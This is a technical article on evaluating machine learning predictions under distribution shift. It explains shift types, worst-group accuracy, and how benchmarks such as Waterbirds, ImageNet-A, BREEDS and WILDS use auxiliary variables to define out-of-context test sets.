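# Evaluating out-of-distribution prediction using auxiliary structure in data

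## What is prediction under distribution shift, and why does testing it need more than inputs and labels?

Machine learning models predict a label from an input, such as the species from a photograph or the presence of a tumour from a tissue slide. Developers usually test a model on examples set aside at random from the data they collected, so the test examples resemble the training examples. Once in use, the model receives data from other places, times and populations. A distribution shift is a difference between the probability distribution of the training data and that of the data the model later receives. Prediction under distribution shift is the problem of predicting labels correctly despite that difference.

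*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) describes a well-known failure of this kind. A commercial image tagger labeled a photograph of a cow in a pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but did not return that label for a cow on a beach. The tagger probably treated grass as evidence for cows, because most photographs of cows have grass in them. A few photographs from one tagger are weak evidence, but the paper also measured the effect on images from twenty camera traps. Each camera trap stays in one place and fires automatically, so the background hardly changes between images. The error rate was 19.06% at locations seen in training and 41.04% at new ones.

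In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) describe a thought experiment in which most of the cows in a training set stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. A network can reach a low training error by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", but it will then fail on cows on sandy beaches. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when there is no reason to expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) instead defines a spurious attribute as one that has no causal bearing on the label but correlates strongly with it in the training data. The two definitions usually pick out the same features, but they can disagree. On a farm where every cow stands on grass, for example, grass is spurious only under the causal definition, and a model that relies on it does no harm.

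### Training, testing and the assumption that joins them

Write $X$ for the input and $Y$ for the label. The joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ gives the probability of each combination of the two. Given $n$ training examples $(x_i, y_i)$ from a distribution $P_{\text{train}}$, the standard procedure is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which looks for the model $f$ with the smallest average loss:

$$L_{\text{ERM}}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

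For classification, the loss $\ell$ is usually the negative log-likelihood, also called cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct label. The loss is about 0.01 if that probability is 0.99, and about 3 if it is 0.05. The formula doesn't take into account why a feature goes together with a label. If 95 of 100 cow photographs show grass, relying on grass lowers the loss on those 95 and raises it on the other 5. This reduces the overall loss as long as the model has no better way to tell the animals apart.

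ERM is justified by the IID assumption that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains that minimizing the average training loss can give good test performance when this assumption holds, but may fail severely when $P_{\text{train}}$ and $P_{\text{test}}$ differ. The survey adds that no model can generalize to a test distribution that bears no resemblance to the training distribution, so the kind and degree of shift must be limited.

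### How a joint distribution can change

The joint distribution factors in two ways, as $P(X)\,P(Y|X)$ and as $P(Y)\,P(X|Y)$, and the common names for shifts go by the factor that moves.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation of label to input, $P(Y|X)$, stays the same. For example, images from different scanners look different, but the same findings still warrant the same diagnosis. *Causality matters in medical imaging* lists scanners and imaging protocols among the most notorious sources of shift in that field.

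In label shift, the frequencies of the labels change while the distribution of inputs for each label, $P(X|Y)$, stays the same. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* reports 36 malignant cases among 78 in a test set from Duke, 27 among 103 at Emory, and 447 among 449 in a third dataset. A model calibrated to the Duke data will overstate the risk at Emory. Such calibration errors are fairly easy to correct, at least in simple linear models, according to *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*. But real shifts seldom change only the label frequencies. The Emory patients were also younger than those at Duke, so the inputs for each label probably changed too.

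Concept shift is a change in $P(Y|X)$. For example, two health centres may use different grading scales and so label the same image differently. A better image model does not help here. According to *Causality matters in medical imaging*, there is no clear solution without explicit assumptions about what changed, and it may be necessary to recalibrate the labels or re-annotate part of the data.

The cow on the beach fits more than one of these names, depending on how much of the input is considered. For whole photographs, it is a covariate shift, because beaches become more common but a person would still call the animal a cow. If only the background is considered, the relation to the label changes, because sand now appears with cows more often than it did. This is typical of spurious correlations, where the full input still determines the label as before but the part the model relies on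 has lost its connection with the label.

### Data as a mixture of domains

A different way to describe a shift starts from the sources of the data. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets from real applications, attach to each example a domain $d$: the hospital, camera, user or year from which it came. Each domain has its own fixed distribution $P_d$, and the training and test distributions are mixtures of the same domains with different weights:

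$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d, \qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} P_d$$

Only the weights $q_d$ change between training and test. Suppose there are three hospitals. A developer who trains on the first two in equal parts and tests on the third has training weights of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and test weights of (0, 0, 1). This is domain generalization, in which no test domain occurs in training. If the training weights are (0.9, 0.1, 0) and the test weights are (0.5, 0.5, 0), the change is a subpopulation shift, in which every test domain occurs in training but the proportions differ. The boundary between the two is not sharp, because a domain may be very rare in training. Some datasets combine them. In one set of satellite images, the test images come from new years but from regions that also occur in training.

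The mixture formulation is compatible with the division into covariate, label and concept shift, because domains can differ in any factor of the joint distribution and a change in their weights can therefore produce any of the three. For example, if two hospitals grade the same image differently, moving weight from one to the other changes $P(Y|X)$ for a model that does not know which hospital an image came from. The formulation is useful in practice because it replaces the vague question of how far the test data differ from the training data with the question of which sources each contains, which evaluators can often answer from records.

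### Average and worst-group accuracy

A test designer can also divide data more finely than by domain. A group is usually defined as the examples that share both a label and a value of some further attribute. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) created the standard example, the Waterbirds dataset, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They combined photographs of birds with backgrounds from another collection, so that water birds mostly appear over water and land birds mostly over land. The two labels and two backgrounds give four groups. Only 56 of the 4,795 training examples are water birds on land.

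Let $\text{acc}_g$ be the share of correct predictions on group $g$, and $q_g$ the share of test examples in that group. Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy are then

$$\text{acc}_{\text{avg}} = \sum_g q_g\,\text{acc}_g, \qquad \text{acc}_{\text{worst}} = \min_g \text{acc}_g$$

With ordinary ERM training, an image classifier reached an average accuracy of 97.3% on Waterbirds but a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. The gap was wider for classifying hair colour in celebrity photographs, where gender was the further attribute (94.8% and 41.1%), and narrower for classifying the logical relation between two sentences (82.5% and 65.7%). All of these models were nearly perfect on the training data, even on their worst groups. Average accuracy can stay high despite such gaps because the affected groups are small. Water birds on land make up about 1.2% of the Waterbirds training data. In test data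 with the same share, a 40% error rate on that group would lower average accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest average accuracy that any subpopulation shift over those groups can produce. This is because average accuracy is linear in the weights $q_g$, so it is lowest when all the weight is on the worst group. Koh and colleagues therefore usually evaluate models under subpopulation shift by their performance on the worst domain. For domain generalization, they usually use average performance on the new domains.

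The guarantee covers only the groups defined in advance, and it holds only if the distribution within each group stays the same. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tests this condition with a version of Waterbirds in which the mix of species inside the minority group changes. Most of the existing methods in the comparison lost a notable part of their worst-group accuracy, although the group labels stayed the same.

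### Predicting, detecting, and objects out of context

The phrase "out of distribution" (OOD) covers tasks that need different tests. In OOD prediction, the model must predict the correct label for inputs that come from a different distribution than the training data but whose labels are still among those it can predict. In OOD detection, the task is to identify inputs that come from a different distribution, usually so that the system can decline to answer. A detector computes a score for each input, for instance from the model's confidence, and compares it with a threshold.

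Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, use the example of an airplane shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. Neither label is correct, so accuracy has no meaning, and the only sensible test is whether the airplane is detected as foreign. They also argue that learning to classify does not teach a network to detect foreign inputs. A network can learn to separate airplanes, cats and trucks without learning what separates cats from dogs. When they used the internal features of such a network to detect dogs as foreign, the score was 0.537 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

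Generalizing to unusual inputs can conflict with detecting them. Given an image of a cow on a beach, a model that generalizes well should answer "cow", while a detector of unusual inputs should flag the image. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, try to capture this conflict with a combined metric. They define "semantic shift" as a change in $P(Y|X)$ with $P(X)$ fixed, but they test it with images of unseen categories, which surely change $P(X)$ too.

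Out-of-context prediction is a narrower notion. *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems* (Madras and Zemel, 2021) uses "out-of-context" for examples that are uncommon under the training distribution but not impossible, and "OOD" for inputs that typically come from a different domain than the training set. For example, a picture of a cow on pavement is out of context if the training set has a few such pictures, whereas photographs from a new country come from a different domain. In the mixture formulation, out-of-context prediction is close to subpopulation shift, and prediction on a different domain is close to domain generalization. The distinction is not absolute, because a test set made up only of rare examples has a different distribution from the training data, even though each example could have appeared in training.

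The subject here is prediction, both on OOD inputs and on out-of-context ones. Detection has methods and benchmarks of its own.

### Why inputs and labels are not enough

A random split of a dataset is enough to test a model in distribution. Yu and colleagues point out that the dataset comes with no rule for an OOD split, so someone must decide how to divide it and what shift the division represents. Standard practice often removes the information needed to make that decision. Arjovsky and colleagues mention the handwritten digits of the NIST collection, which came from different writers under different conditions. The makers of the popular MNIST version shuffled the digits so that the training and test sets held similar mixes of writers. This brought the two distributions together but discarded the information about what stays stable from one writer to the next.

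One might hope to recover the lost information from the inputs and labels by clever analysis. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that this is impossible without further assumptions, and give a small example. Handwritten digits have a shape and a colour, each of which matches a binary label most of the time. The data come from two environments (domains whose identity a training method may or may not receive), in equal parts. Two quite different processes could have produced them:

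| Share of examples in which the feature matches the label | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Both pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process A: shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Process A: colour | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Process B: shape | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Process B: colour | 85% | 85% | 85% |

In process A, shape is the stable feature and colour the spurious one, and in process B it is the reverse. The pooled columns are the same for both processes, as are the full pooled joint distributions of shape, colour and label, so no analysis of the pooled data can tell the processes apart. The difference is visible only if we know which environment each example came from.

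Lin and colleagues then trained models on both versions and tested them on data where the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time. A method that infers environments from inputs and labels alone reached 67.2% accuracy under process A and 17.8% under process B, because its built-in assumption about which feature is spurious suited only process A. Invariant risk minimization, the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, looks for features that have the same relation to the label in every environment. It was given the true environments and reached 66.4% under process A and 84.7% under process B.

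The theorem concerns training, but testing has the same difficulty. To build a test set in which the spurious feature misleads a model, a designer has to know which feature is spurious, and the pooled data are consistent with either answer. The designer may know from experience that a digit is defined by its shape, not its colour, but that knowledge is extra information from outside the dataset.

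Lin and colleagues suggest more easily obtained sources for this information, such as the time of an observation, its location, or other metadata. Madras and Zemel base a general recipe for benchmarks on auxiliary variables like these, which provide information beyond the input and the label. But not every auxiliary variable is useful. As *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) stresses, invariant risk minimization works only if the spurious correlation varies across the environments. If colour had matched the label 85% of the time in both environments of process A, the environment labels would have been useless for distinguishing colour from shape.

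There is also more than one defensible way to define the shift. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticize the definition of OOD data as data with a different distribution, and distinguish four types that the term conflates. For detection, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) leaves the meaning of "distribution" to the application. Even after choosing an attribute, a designer may have to decide how to assign its values. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) defines groups by class and one confounding attribute, and says that when the attribute is background colour or object size, the assignment of its two values is arbitrary. A designer can divide one collection of cow photographs by background, country, camera or year, and each division gives a different test set even though the photographs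 and their labels stay the same.

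## How does an auxiliary variable become a benchmark?

Building a benchmark means choosing one way to divide the data and stating it precisely enough that others can reproduce it. Madras and Zemel noticed that published benchmarks make this choice in much the same way, and they described the common procedure in three steps:

1. Identify an auxiliary variable $C$ that has a value for many or all of the examples.
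2. Decide what should count as out of context, and express the decision as a criterion $\varphi(C)$, which equals 1 for the examples that count and 0 for the rest.
3. Restrict the test set to examples with $\varphi = 1$. Optionally, also restrict the training set to examples with $\varphi = 0$.

For the cow photographs, $C$ could be the type of ground under the animal, and $\varphi$ could equal 1 for anything other than grass. The designer needs $C$ to build the test, but the model can make predictions without it. Madras and Zemel leave open whether developers may also use $C$ during training.

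The recipe places almost no restriction on $\varphi$. A variable with ten possible values allows 1,022 criteria, excluding the two that mark every example or none. Most of them would be pointless, and the recipe doesn't help designers find the good ones. It is useful because it requires designers to write down what "out of context" means for their benchmark, so critics can argue about a definite criterion.

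### Rare cases and unseen cases

The optional part of the third step looks like a detail, but it changes what the benchmark measures. Let $P_0$ and $P_1$ be the distributions of examples with $\varphi = 0$ and $\varphi = 1$, and let $\pi$ be the share of training examples with $\varphi = 1$. Then

$$P_{\text{train}} = (1-\pi)\,P_0 + \pi\,P_1, \qquad P_{\text{test}} = P_1$$

Without the restriction on training data, $\pi$ is small but positive. This is out-of-context prediction, and the benchmark measures how much the model learned from the few cows on pavement in its training data. With the restriction, $\pi = 0$, and the benchmark measures how well the model handles a kind of example that never occurred in training, as in domain generalization.

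Restricting the training data is not always sensible, because it can remove the only evidence that the background doesn't determine the label. If the designer removes the few cows that are not on grass and the few camels that are not on sand, a classifier that recognizes only the ground fits the remaining labels as well as one that recognizes the animals. This problem is milder when $C$ has many values. If the designer holds out some cameras and trains on 200 others, the model can still learn that the same species appears against different backgrounds.

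The restriction also requires a value of $C$ for every training example, whereas Madras and Zemel require one only for a large enough part of the data. If a designer keeps training images whose ground is unknown, some may show cows on pavement, and the "unseen" case would then be rare rather than absent from training.

### Five benchmarks in one scheme

Madras and Zemel apply the scheme to five existing benchmarks. iWildCam and FMoW, both from the WILDS collection, use the camera and the date of each image, respectively. Waterbirds uses the background. The other two start from ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. *BREEDS* (2020) merges ImageNet classes into broader ones and holds out some of the original classes. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a set of new photographs that existing networks misclassify.

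| Benchmark | Auxiliary variable $C$ | Type of $C$ | $\varphi = 1$ when | Training examples with $\varphi = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background (water or land) | Binary | The background disagrees with the label | About 5% |
| iWildCam | Camera | Categorical | The camera is not one of 245 training cameras | None |
| FMoW | Date of the satellite image | Ordered | The year is 2013 or later | None |
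| ImageNet-A | Loss of reference networks | Continuous | The loss is at least $-\log 0.15 \approx 1.90$ | Not restricted |
| BREEDS | Subclass | Categorical | The subclass is in a held-out subset | None |

Waterbirds and ImageNet-A fit the recipe less closely than the table suggests. The recipe makes $\varphi$ a function of $C$ alone, but both benchmarks' criteria also depend on the label. Waterbirds needs it because a water background is unusual only for a land bird, and ImageNet-A needs it because the loss is computed from the probability of the correct class. Both benchmarks also use new images rather than simply selecting from an existing test set, with the Waterbirds images made for the benchmark and the ImageNet-A images downloaded.

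### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds from bird photographs annotated with each bird's species and a mask of its outline. They labelled seabirds, such as albatrosses, gulls and puffins, and waterfowl, such as mallards and grebes, as water birds, and all other species as land birds. They then cut out each bird along its mask and pasted it onto either a water background (an ocean or natural lake) or a land background (a bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, they put 95% of the birds with each label on the matching background and 5% on the other. In the validation and test sets, they split the birds with each label evenly between the two backgrounds.

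The effect of the criterion is easy to calculate. The 56 water birds on land are 5% of the water birds in the training set, so roughly 1,120 of the 4,795 images show water birds and 3,675 show land birds. The four groups then have approximately these sizes:

| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Water birds | 1,060 | 56 |
| Land birds | 180 | 3,500 |

A classifier could ignore the bird and predict "water bird" exactly when the background is water. It would be right on about 4,560 training images, or 95%. The 240 or so it got wrong would be exactly the training images with $\varphi = 1$, so its accuracy on such images would be 0%. On the whole test set, where half of the backgrounds disagree with the label, its accuracy would be 50%. Sagawa and colleagues compute average test accuracy by weighting each group by its share of the training data, which would raise the classifier's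 score to 95%.

In a test set with only $\varphi = 1$ images, all water birds are on land and all land birds are on water, so the background still predicts the label perfectly. A classifier could score 100% from the background alone by answering "water bird" for land and "land bird" for water. Training on the Waterbirds training set would not produce such a classifier, but tuning a model on $\varphi = 1$ images alone could move it towards one. It is safer to keep both kinds of image in the validation and test sets and report results on each separately.

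### Holding out subclasses

ImageNet's classes are narrow, and many are single breeds of dog. In BREEDS, the label is a broader superclass, such as "dog", and the original class becomes the auxiliary variable. The model trains on some subclasses of each superclass and is tested on the others. For example, it might learn "dog" from terriers and hounds and then have to recognize poodles as dogs. *BREEDS* requires no new photographs and keeps ImageNet's own division into training and validation images for each subclass.

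The difficult part is forming the superclasses. ImageNet's classes come from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. An earlier project merged these classes into 36 superclasses by clustering WordNet from the bottom up, but *BREEDS* points out several faults in them. They differ greatly in breadth. One, "covering", includes both window shades and pajamas, which look very different. It also shares 49 ImageNet classes with another, "commodity".

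These faults would spoil a test of generalization. A network that has learned "covering" from pajamas has no visual reason to apply the label to a window shade, so we could infer nothing about its robustness from an error. An image that belongs to two superclasses has two correct labels. BREEDS therefore uses a modified hierarchy. According to *Self-Supervised Classification Network* (2021), which uses four of the BREEDS tasks, the hierarchy was recalibrated so that classes on the same level have the same visual granularity. The task Entity13 has 13 broad superclasses, such as "bird" and "furniture". Entity30 has 30 narrower ones and separates passerines from aquatic birds. Living17 contains only animals, including wolves, foxes and bears.

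BREEDS is a case of domain generalization under the definitions used here, because its test subclasses are absent from training, although its title uses the term "subpopulation shift". Its difficulty depends on which subclasses the designer holds out. The shift is slight if one terrier breed is in training and a similar one is in the test set. It is much larger if all the small dogs are in training and all the large ones are in the test set, even when the superclass and the number of held-out breeds are the same.

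### Images that a reference network gets wrong

For ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues first selected 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes so that confusing any two would be a serious error. An example is mistaking a Persian cat for a candle, as opposed to one kind of terrier for another. They downloaded images for these classes from websites where users label or tag their pictures, because the original ImageNet test set was too small to supply enough hard examples.

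They filtered the downloads with two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. Each version classified ten crops of every image. They discarded an image if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class a probability above 15%. They then kept at most 15 images for each type of confusion, such as Persian cat for lynx, so that a few common errors would not dominate. Finally, graduate students who had memorized the classes selected clear images that showed only one class. For dragonflies, the number of images fell from 81,413 to 8,925 after the networks' filter, to 1,452 after the limit on confusions, and to 80 after selection by hand. The full dataset has 7,500 images.

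The 15% rule is a threshold on the minimum loss of the two networks, not the maximum as Madras and Zemel describe it, because an image survives only if both networks give the correct class a probability of 15% or less. The difference matters to anyone rebuilding the dataset from the formula, although the formula alone would not be enough. Madras and Zemel acknowledge that several further filters follow it, some of them heavily manual.

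Choosing test examples by a model's errors penalizes that model by construction. The two networks used to filter ImageNet-A must score about 0% on it, however good they are, because Hendrycks and colleagues removed the images these networks classified correctly.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that networks that played no part in the selection also misclassify the images. A newly trained ResNet-50 classified only 2.17% of them correctly. AlexNet, VGG-16 and DenseNet-121, which have different architectures, scored 1.77%, 2.63% and 2.16%. Ordinary classifiers usually reach 90% or more on ordinary images of the same 200 classes. If the errors had been specific to the two networks used in the selection, other networks should have classified most of the images correctly. People can still recognize the images, with an accuracy that Hendrycks and colleagues estimate at about 90%.

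This reply shows that the images are hard for many networks, but the comparison between networks may still be unfair. DeiT-small, a vision transformer (a network without convolutions), scored 19.1%. Its lead over ResNet-50 may come partly from greater robustness and partly from being unlike the filter. It was also trained with Mixup, which blends pairs of images and by itself raised a ResNet-50's score from 2.17% to 6.6%. Results within the ResNet family suggest that similarity to the filter is not the main influence. If it were, ResNet-50 should have the lowest score in the family, but the versions with 18 and 34 layers scored lower (1.15% and 1.87%), and the version with 152 layers scored 6.05%. Filtering the same downloads with a transformer would test directly whether the ranking depends on the filter. Until someone does that, small differences between architectures on ImageNet-A should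 be given little weight.

A criterion based on errors also leaves the cause of the errors unknown. After looking at tens of thousands of candidate images, Hendrycks and colleagues describe several causes, including reliance on colour and texture and on backgrounds such as hummingbird feeders. When they trained a ResNet-50 further on 80% of ImageNet-A, its accuracy on the remaining 20% stayed below 2%, so the images probably don't share one feature a network could easily learn to handle. With Waterbirds, a low score on $\varphi = 1$ points directly to the background. But a designer who starts from the background will find only failures that involve it, while ImageNet-A can include failures nobody anticipated. Madras and Zemel concede that people will discover some out-of-context examples only by looking through the data.

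### Describing the data and splitting it

Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *ControlledShifts*, arrived at a similar scheme for autonomous driving, where a model observes a traffic scene and predicts how the road users will move. They use two functions. A characterization function $c$ maps each scenario $s$ to a description, which may be a number or a vector. A splitting function $f$ then assigns the scenario to one of two sets on the basis of that description:

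$$c: \mathcal{S} \to \mathcal{E}, \qquad f: \mathcal{E} \to \{\text{seen}, \text{unseen}\}$$

In Madras and Zemel's notation, $C = c(s)$, and $\varphi = 1$ when $f(c(s))$ is "unseen". Restricting the training data, otherwise optional, is required here because models train only on seen scenarios.

Navarro and colleagues split about 45,000 scenarios from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset in three ways, each with 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing.

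| Split | What $c$ computes | What $f$ holds out |
|---|---|---|
| BackgroundAgents | Number of road users that do not influence the vehicle, according to human annotators | The 15% of scenarios with the most; the test versions leave these road users out |
| EgoSafeShift | A safety-relevance score from the vehicle's point of view | The 15% of scenarios with the highest scores |
| Environments | A numerical summary of the shape of the road network | The clusters that stand out most clearly from the rest |

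Navarro and colleagues write that they know of no earlier work that separates describing scenarios from splitting them. That may be true of trajectory prediction, but Madras and Zemel had already separated $C$ from $\varphi$ in the first two steps of their recipe. The newer method does go beyond that recipe in two ways. First, Madras and Zemel start from information that already exists, while $c$ can be any computation on the scenario, so the description can be designed too. Second, $f$ uses the whole dataset, since whether a scenario is in the top 15%, or in an isolated cluster, depends on all the others.

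The separation is useful because a designer can change one function and keep the other. EgoSafeShift and BackgroundAgents use the same cutoff with different descriptions. A designer could also keep the safety score and hold out the top 5% instead of the top 15%, to see whether errors grow with the severity of the shift. All the splits use the same recordings, so a drop in performance cannot come from a different sensor or file format. Navarro and colleagues conclude that the induced shift is the only variation. This is too strong for BackgroundAgents, because its test scenarios were unusually crowded to begin with and then had part of the crowd removed. Testing on the same crowded scenarios without the removal would separate the two effects.

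Shifted data can be simpler than the training data, as in the Environments split. The clusters that stand out most are the most uniform and consist mainly of long, straight roads with few crossings, so the model trains on complicated city layouts and is tested on simpler ones.

Navarro and colleagues also measure how much the three test sets overlap, dividing the number of scenarios that two sets share by the number that occur in either. The overlap is 9% between Environments and each of the other two, and 1% between BackgroundAgents and EgoSafeShift. They take these low values as evidence that the benchmarks test distinct conditions. But two random selections of 15% of the scenarios would overlap by about 8%, since they would share 2.25% of all scenarios out of the 27.75% that occur in at least one. The 9% is therefore about what chance would produce, and is consistent with unrelated descriptions.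 The 1% is well below chance, which suggests that the number of background agents and the safety score are inversely related, and so that those two benchmarks are distinct but not independent.

### Choosing the variable and the threshold

The type of $C$ determines what else the designer has to decide. A binary variable needs no threshold but can be coarse, as when oceans and lakes both count as water. With a categorical variable, the designer must choose which values to hold out, and the values have no order to guide the choice. Dates are ordered, and models are used on data from after their training, so the natural choice is to hold out the latest years, though the designer must still choose the cutoff year.

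A continuous variable always needs a threshold, which can be absolute or relative. The 15% probability threshold in ImageNet-A is absolute. It means the same for every class, but Hendrycks and colleagues could not know in advance how many images would pass. A relative threshold, such as the top 15%, fixes the size of the test set, but its meaning depends on the dataset. The most safety-relevant 15% of scenarios from quiet suburbs may be less dangerous than an average scenario from a city centre.

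A stricter threshold makes the test set more extreme but also smaller, so the score is less certain. For a model with true accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent examples, the standard error of the measured accuracy is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With $p = 0.6$ and $n = 56$, the standard error is 6.5 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish most competing methods. With ten times as many examples, it is about 2 points.

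This is why Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in their test set, which they could do because they made the images themselves. They could not produce more examples of rare groups for their other datasets. In the celebrity photographs, only 1,387 of 162,770 training images show blond men. For their sentence-pair dataset, they reshuffled the data and used half of it, instead of the usual 10% or so, for validation and testing, so that these sets had enough examples of the rare groups.

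### Found, pasted and restyled images

A designer can look for unusual examples in existing data or make them. Yu and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the designer generates all the data from equations. In one example, which comes from the work on invariant risk minimization, an environment variable $E$ sets the amount of noise:

$$X_{\text{inv}} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, E^2), \qquad Y = X_{\text{inv}} + \mathcal{N}(0, E^2), \qquad X_{\text{sp}} = Y + \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

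Regressing $Y$ on $X_{\text{inv}}$ gives a slope of 1 in every environment, while regressing $Y$ on $X_{\text{sp}}$ gives a slope of $2E^2/(2E^2+1)$, which rises from 0.02 at $E = 0.1$ to 0.67 at $E = 1$. The designer knows which feature is stable, but the data are unlike anything a deployed model would receive.

Waterbirds pastes real birds onto real scenes, so only the combination is artificial. A cut-out bird may have odd edges or lighting, but this is true of all four groups, so it cannot easily explain why a model does worse on one of them. In natural photographs, a water bird on land might also differ in posture or in distance from the camera, and these effects would be hard to separate from that of the background. However, this clean separation may also make the task too easy. Madras and Zemel suspect that partly artificial datasets like Waterbirds make training methods that receive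 the background as an input look more beneficial than they are.

Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized Meta-Album*, change the whole image instead of the background. They use style transfer, which gives a photograph the colours and textures of another picture while keeping its subject recognizable. They took 20 classes from each of 12 image datasets and rendered every image in 20 styles, including schools of painting and natural scenes such as clouds. Each dataset then has 400 groups, one for each combination of class and style, for a total of 4,800, compared with four in Waterbirds. They would prefer natural variation, but its sources are usually unknown or impossible to control. They argue that changes of style resemble differences between sensors, seasons or tissue stains. This analogy is plausible for colour and texture, but a model that recognizes birds in Cubist images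 may still fail on slides from a new hospital.

Style transfer can also destroy information about the subject. To limit this, Mussard and colleagues left out datasets in which recognition depends mainly on colour, and kept only styles for which a classifier retained more than 80% of its accuracy on the original images. They put all restyled versions of a photograph in the same split, so that a model is never tested on a photograph it was trained on in another style.

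The main advantage is control over the spurious correlation. In one setup, Mussard and colleagues select $K$ classes and $K$ styles and pair each class with one style. They keep all training images of the matching pairs but only a fraction $\mu$ of the others. If the groups are equally large to begin with, a classifier that reads only the style has a training accuracy of

$$\frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\mu}$$

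For $K = 2$ and $\mu = 0.05$ this is 95%, as in Waterbirds. For $K = 12$ and the same $\mu$ it is only 65%, because each class now has eleven mismatched styles. Raising the number of groups while keeping $\mu$ fixed therefore also weakens the correlation, and a model may do better for that reason alone. Keeping the figure at 95% with $K = 12$ would require a $\mu$ of about 0.005, which would shrink a group of 200 images to one.

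## How should performance under shift be scored, and against what?

A low score on a shifted test set does not show that the shift hurt performance, because the shifted data may be harder. Koh and colleagues give an example from GlobalWheat, a WILDS dataset in which a model finds the heads of wheat plants in photographs of fields. The training images come from Europe and the test images from North America. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and densely packed heads are harder to detect. If the North American fields are denser, a model will do worse on them even if it was trained only on North American images.

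Write $A(P \to Q)$ for the performance of a model trained on distribution $P$ and tested on distribution $Q$. Evaluators usually test one model on held-out data from its own training distribution and on the shifted data, and subtract. The difference has two parts:

$$A(P_{\text{train}} \to P_{\text{train}}) - A(P_{\text{train}} \to P_{\text{test}}) = \underbrace{A(P_{\text{train}} \to P_{\text{train}}) - A(P_{\text{test}} \to P_{\text{test}})}_{\text{difference in difficulty}} + \underbrace{A(P_{\text{test}} \to P_{\text{test}}) - A(P_{\text{train}} \to P_{\text{test}})}_{\text{cost of the shift}}$$

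Suppose a detector trained in Europe scores 70% on European fields and 50% on North American fields, while a detector trained in North America scores 60% on the North American fields. The shift then accounts for only 10 points of the European detector's 20-point drop. If the second detector scored 75%, the shift would account for 25 points, and the usual comparison of the European detector's two scores would understate its effect.

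### Five ways to measure in-distribution performance

Evaluators want to measure the second part, but this requires labelled training data from the shifted distribution, which they often lack. Koh and colleagues therefore describe five comparisons.

| Comparison | Training data | Test data | Controls for difficulty | Labelled shifted data needed for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | Shifted | Shifted | Yes | As much as the original training set |
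| Mixed-to-test | Original and shifted | Shifted | Yes | A moderate amount |
| Train-to-train | Original | Original | No | None |
| Average | Original | All groups together | No | None |
| Random split | Random sample of all data | Random sample of all data | No | Whatever the random split assigns to training |

Test-to-test is the cleanest comparison, but Koh and colleagues never use it. It needs a second training set as large as the first, and in WILDS the original training set already contains most of the data.

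The mixed-to-test comparison replaces some of the training examples with examples from the shifted distribution and tests on the remaining shifted data. The model has to fit both distributions, so it may do worse on the shifted data than a specialized model would. But the comparison shows whether one model can handle both distributions. If it can't, the shift may be too much for that kind of model, however it is trained. On GlobalWheat, the mixed model scored 63.3% and the model trained without North American images scored 49.6%. Both were tested on the same images, so denser wheat cannot explain the difference.

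The train-to-train comparison needs no training data from the shifted distribution and reuses the model under test. It is reasonable when many domains are randomly assigned to the training and test sets, as with the cameras in iWildCam. It is riskier with few domains. The tumour dataset in WILDS covers only five hospitals, and the one held out for testing might have unusually difficult slides.

For subpopulation shift, the average comparison compares a model's average accuracy with its accuracy on the worst group. Koh and colleagues use it where the groups are too small to train a separate model on each. Like the train-to-train comparison, it does not show whether accuracy on the worst group is low because the group is rare or because it is difficult. The random split comparison shuffles all the data and divides them again, keeping the training set the same size. Koh and colleagues use it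 for only one dataset, of molecules, to match earlier work.

WILDS does not use the same comparison to measure the performance gap on all ten of its datasets, so a larger gap on one dataset does not necessarily mean a more harmful shift. The gaps are also slightly too small because Koh and colleagues chose training settings that suit shifted data.

### What each metric leaves out

The size of a gap also depends on the metric. Average accuracy gives little weight to small groups, as Waterbirds showed. Worst-group accuracy corrects this but is unstable because it depends on a single group. In CivilComments, a WILDS dataset, models detect toxic online comments, and the groups depend on the demographic identities mentioned. Over repeated training runs, the standard deviation was 0.1 points for average accuracy and 3.6 points for worst-group accuracy. Worst-group accuracy also doesn't reflect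 improvements in other groups. If a new method raises accuracy from 70% to 90% on nine of ten groups and leaves the tenth at 60%, worst-group accuracy stays at 60%.

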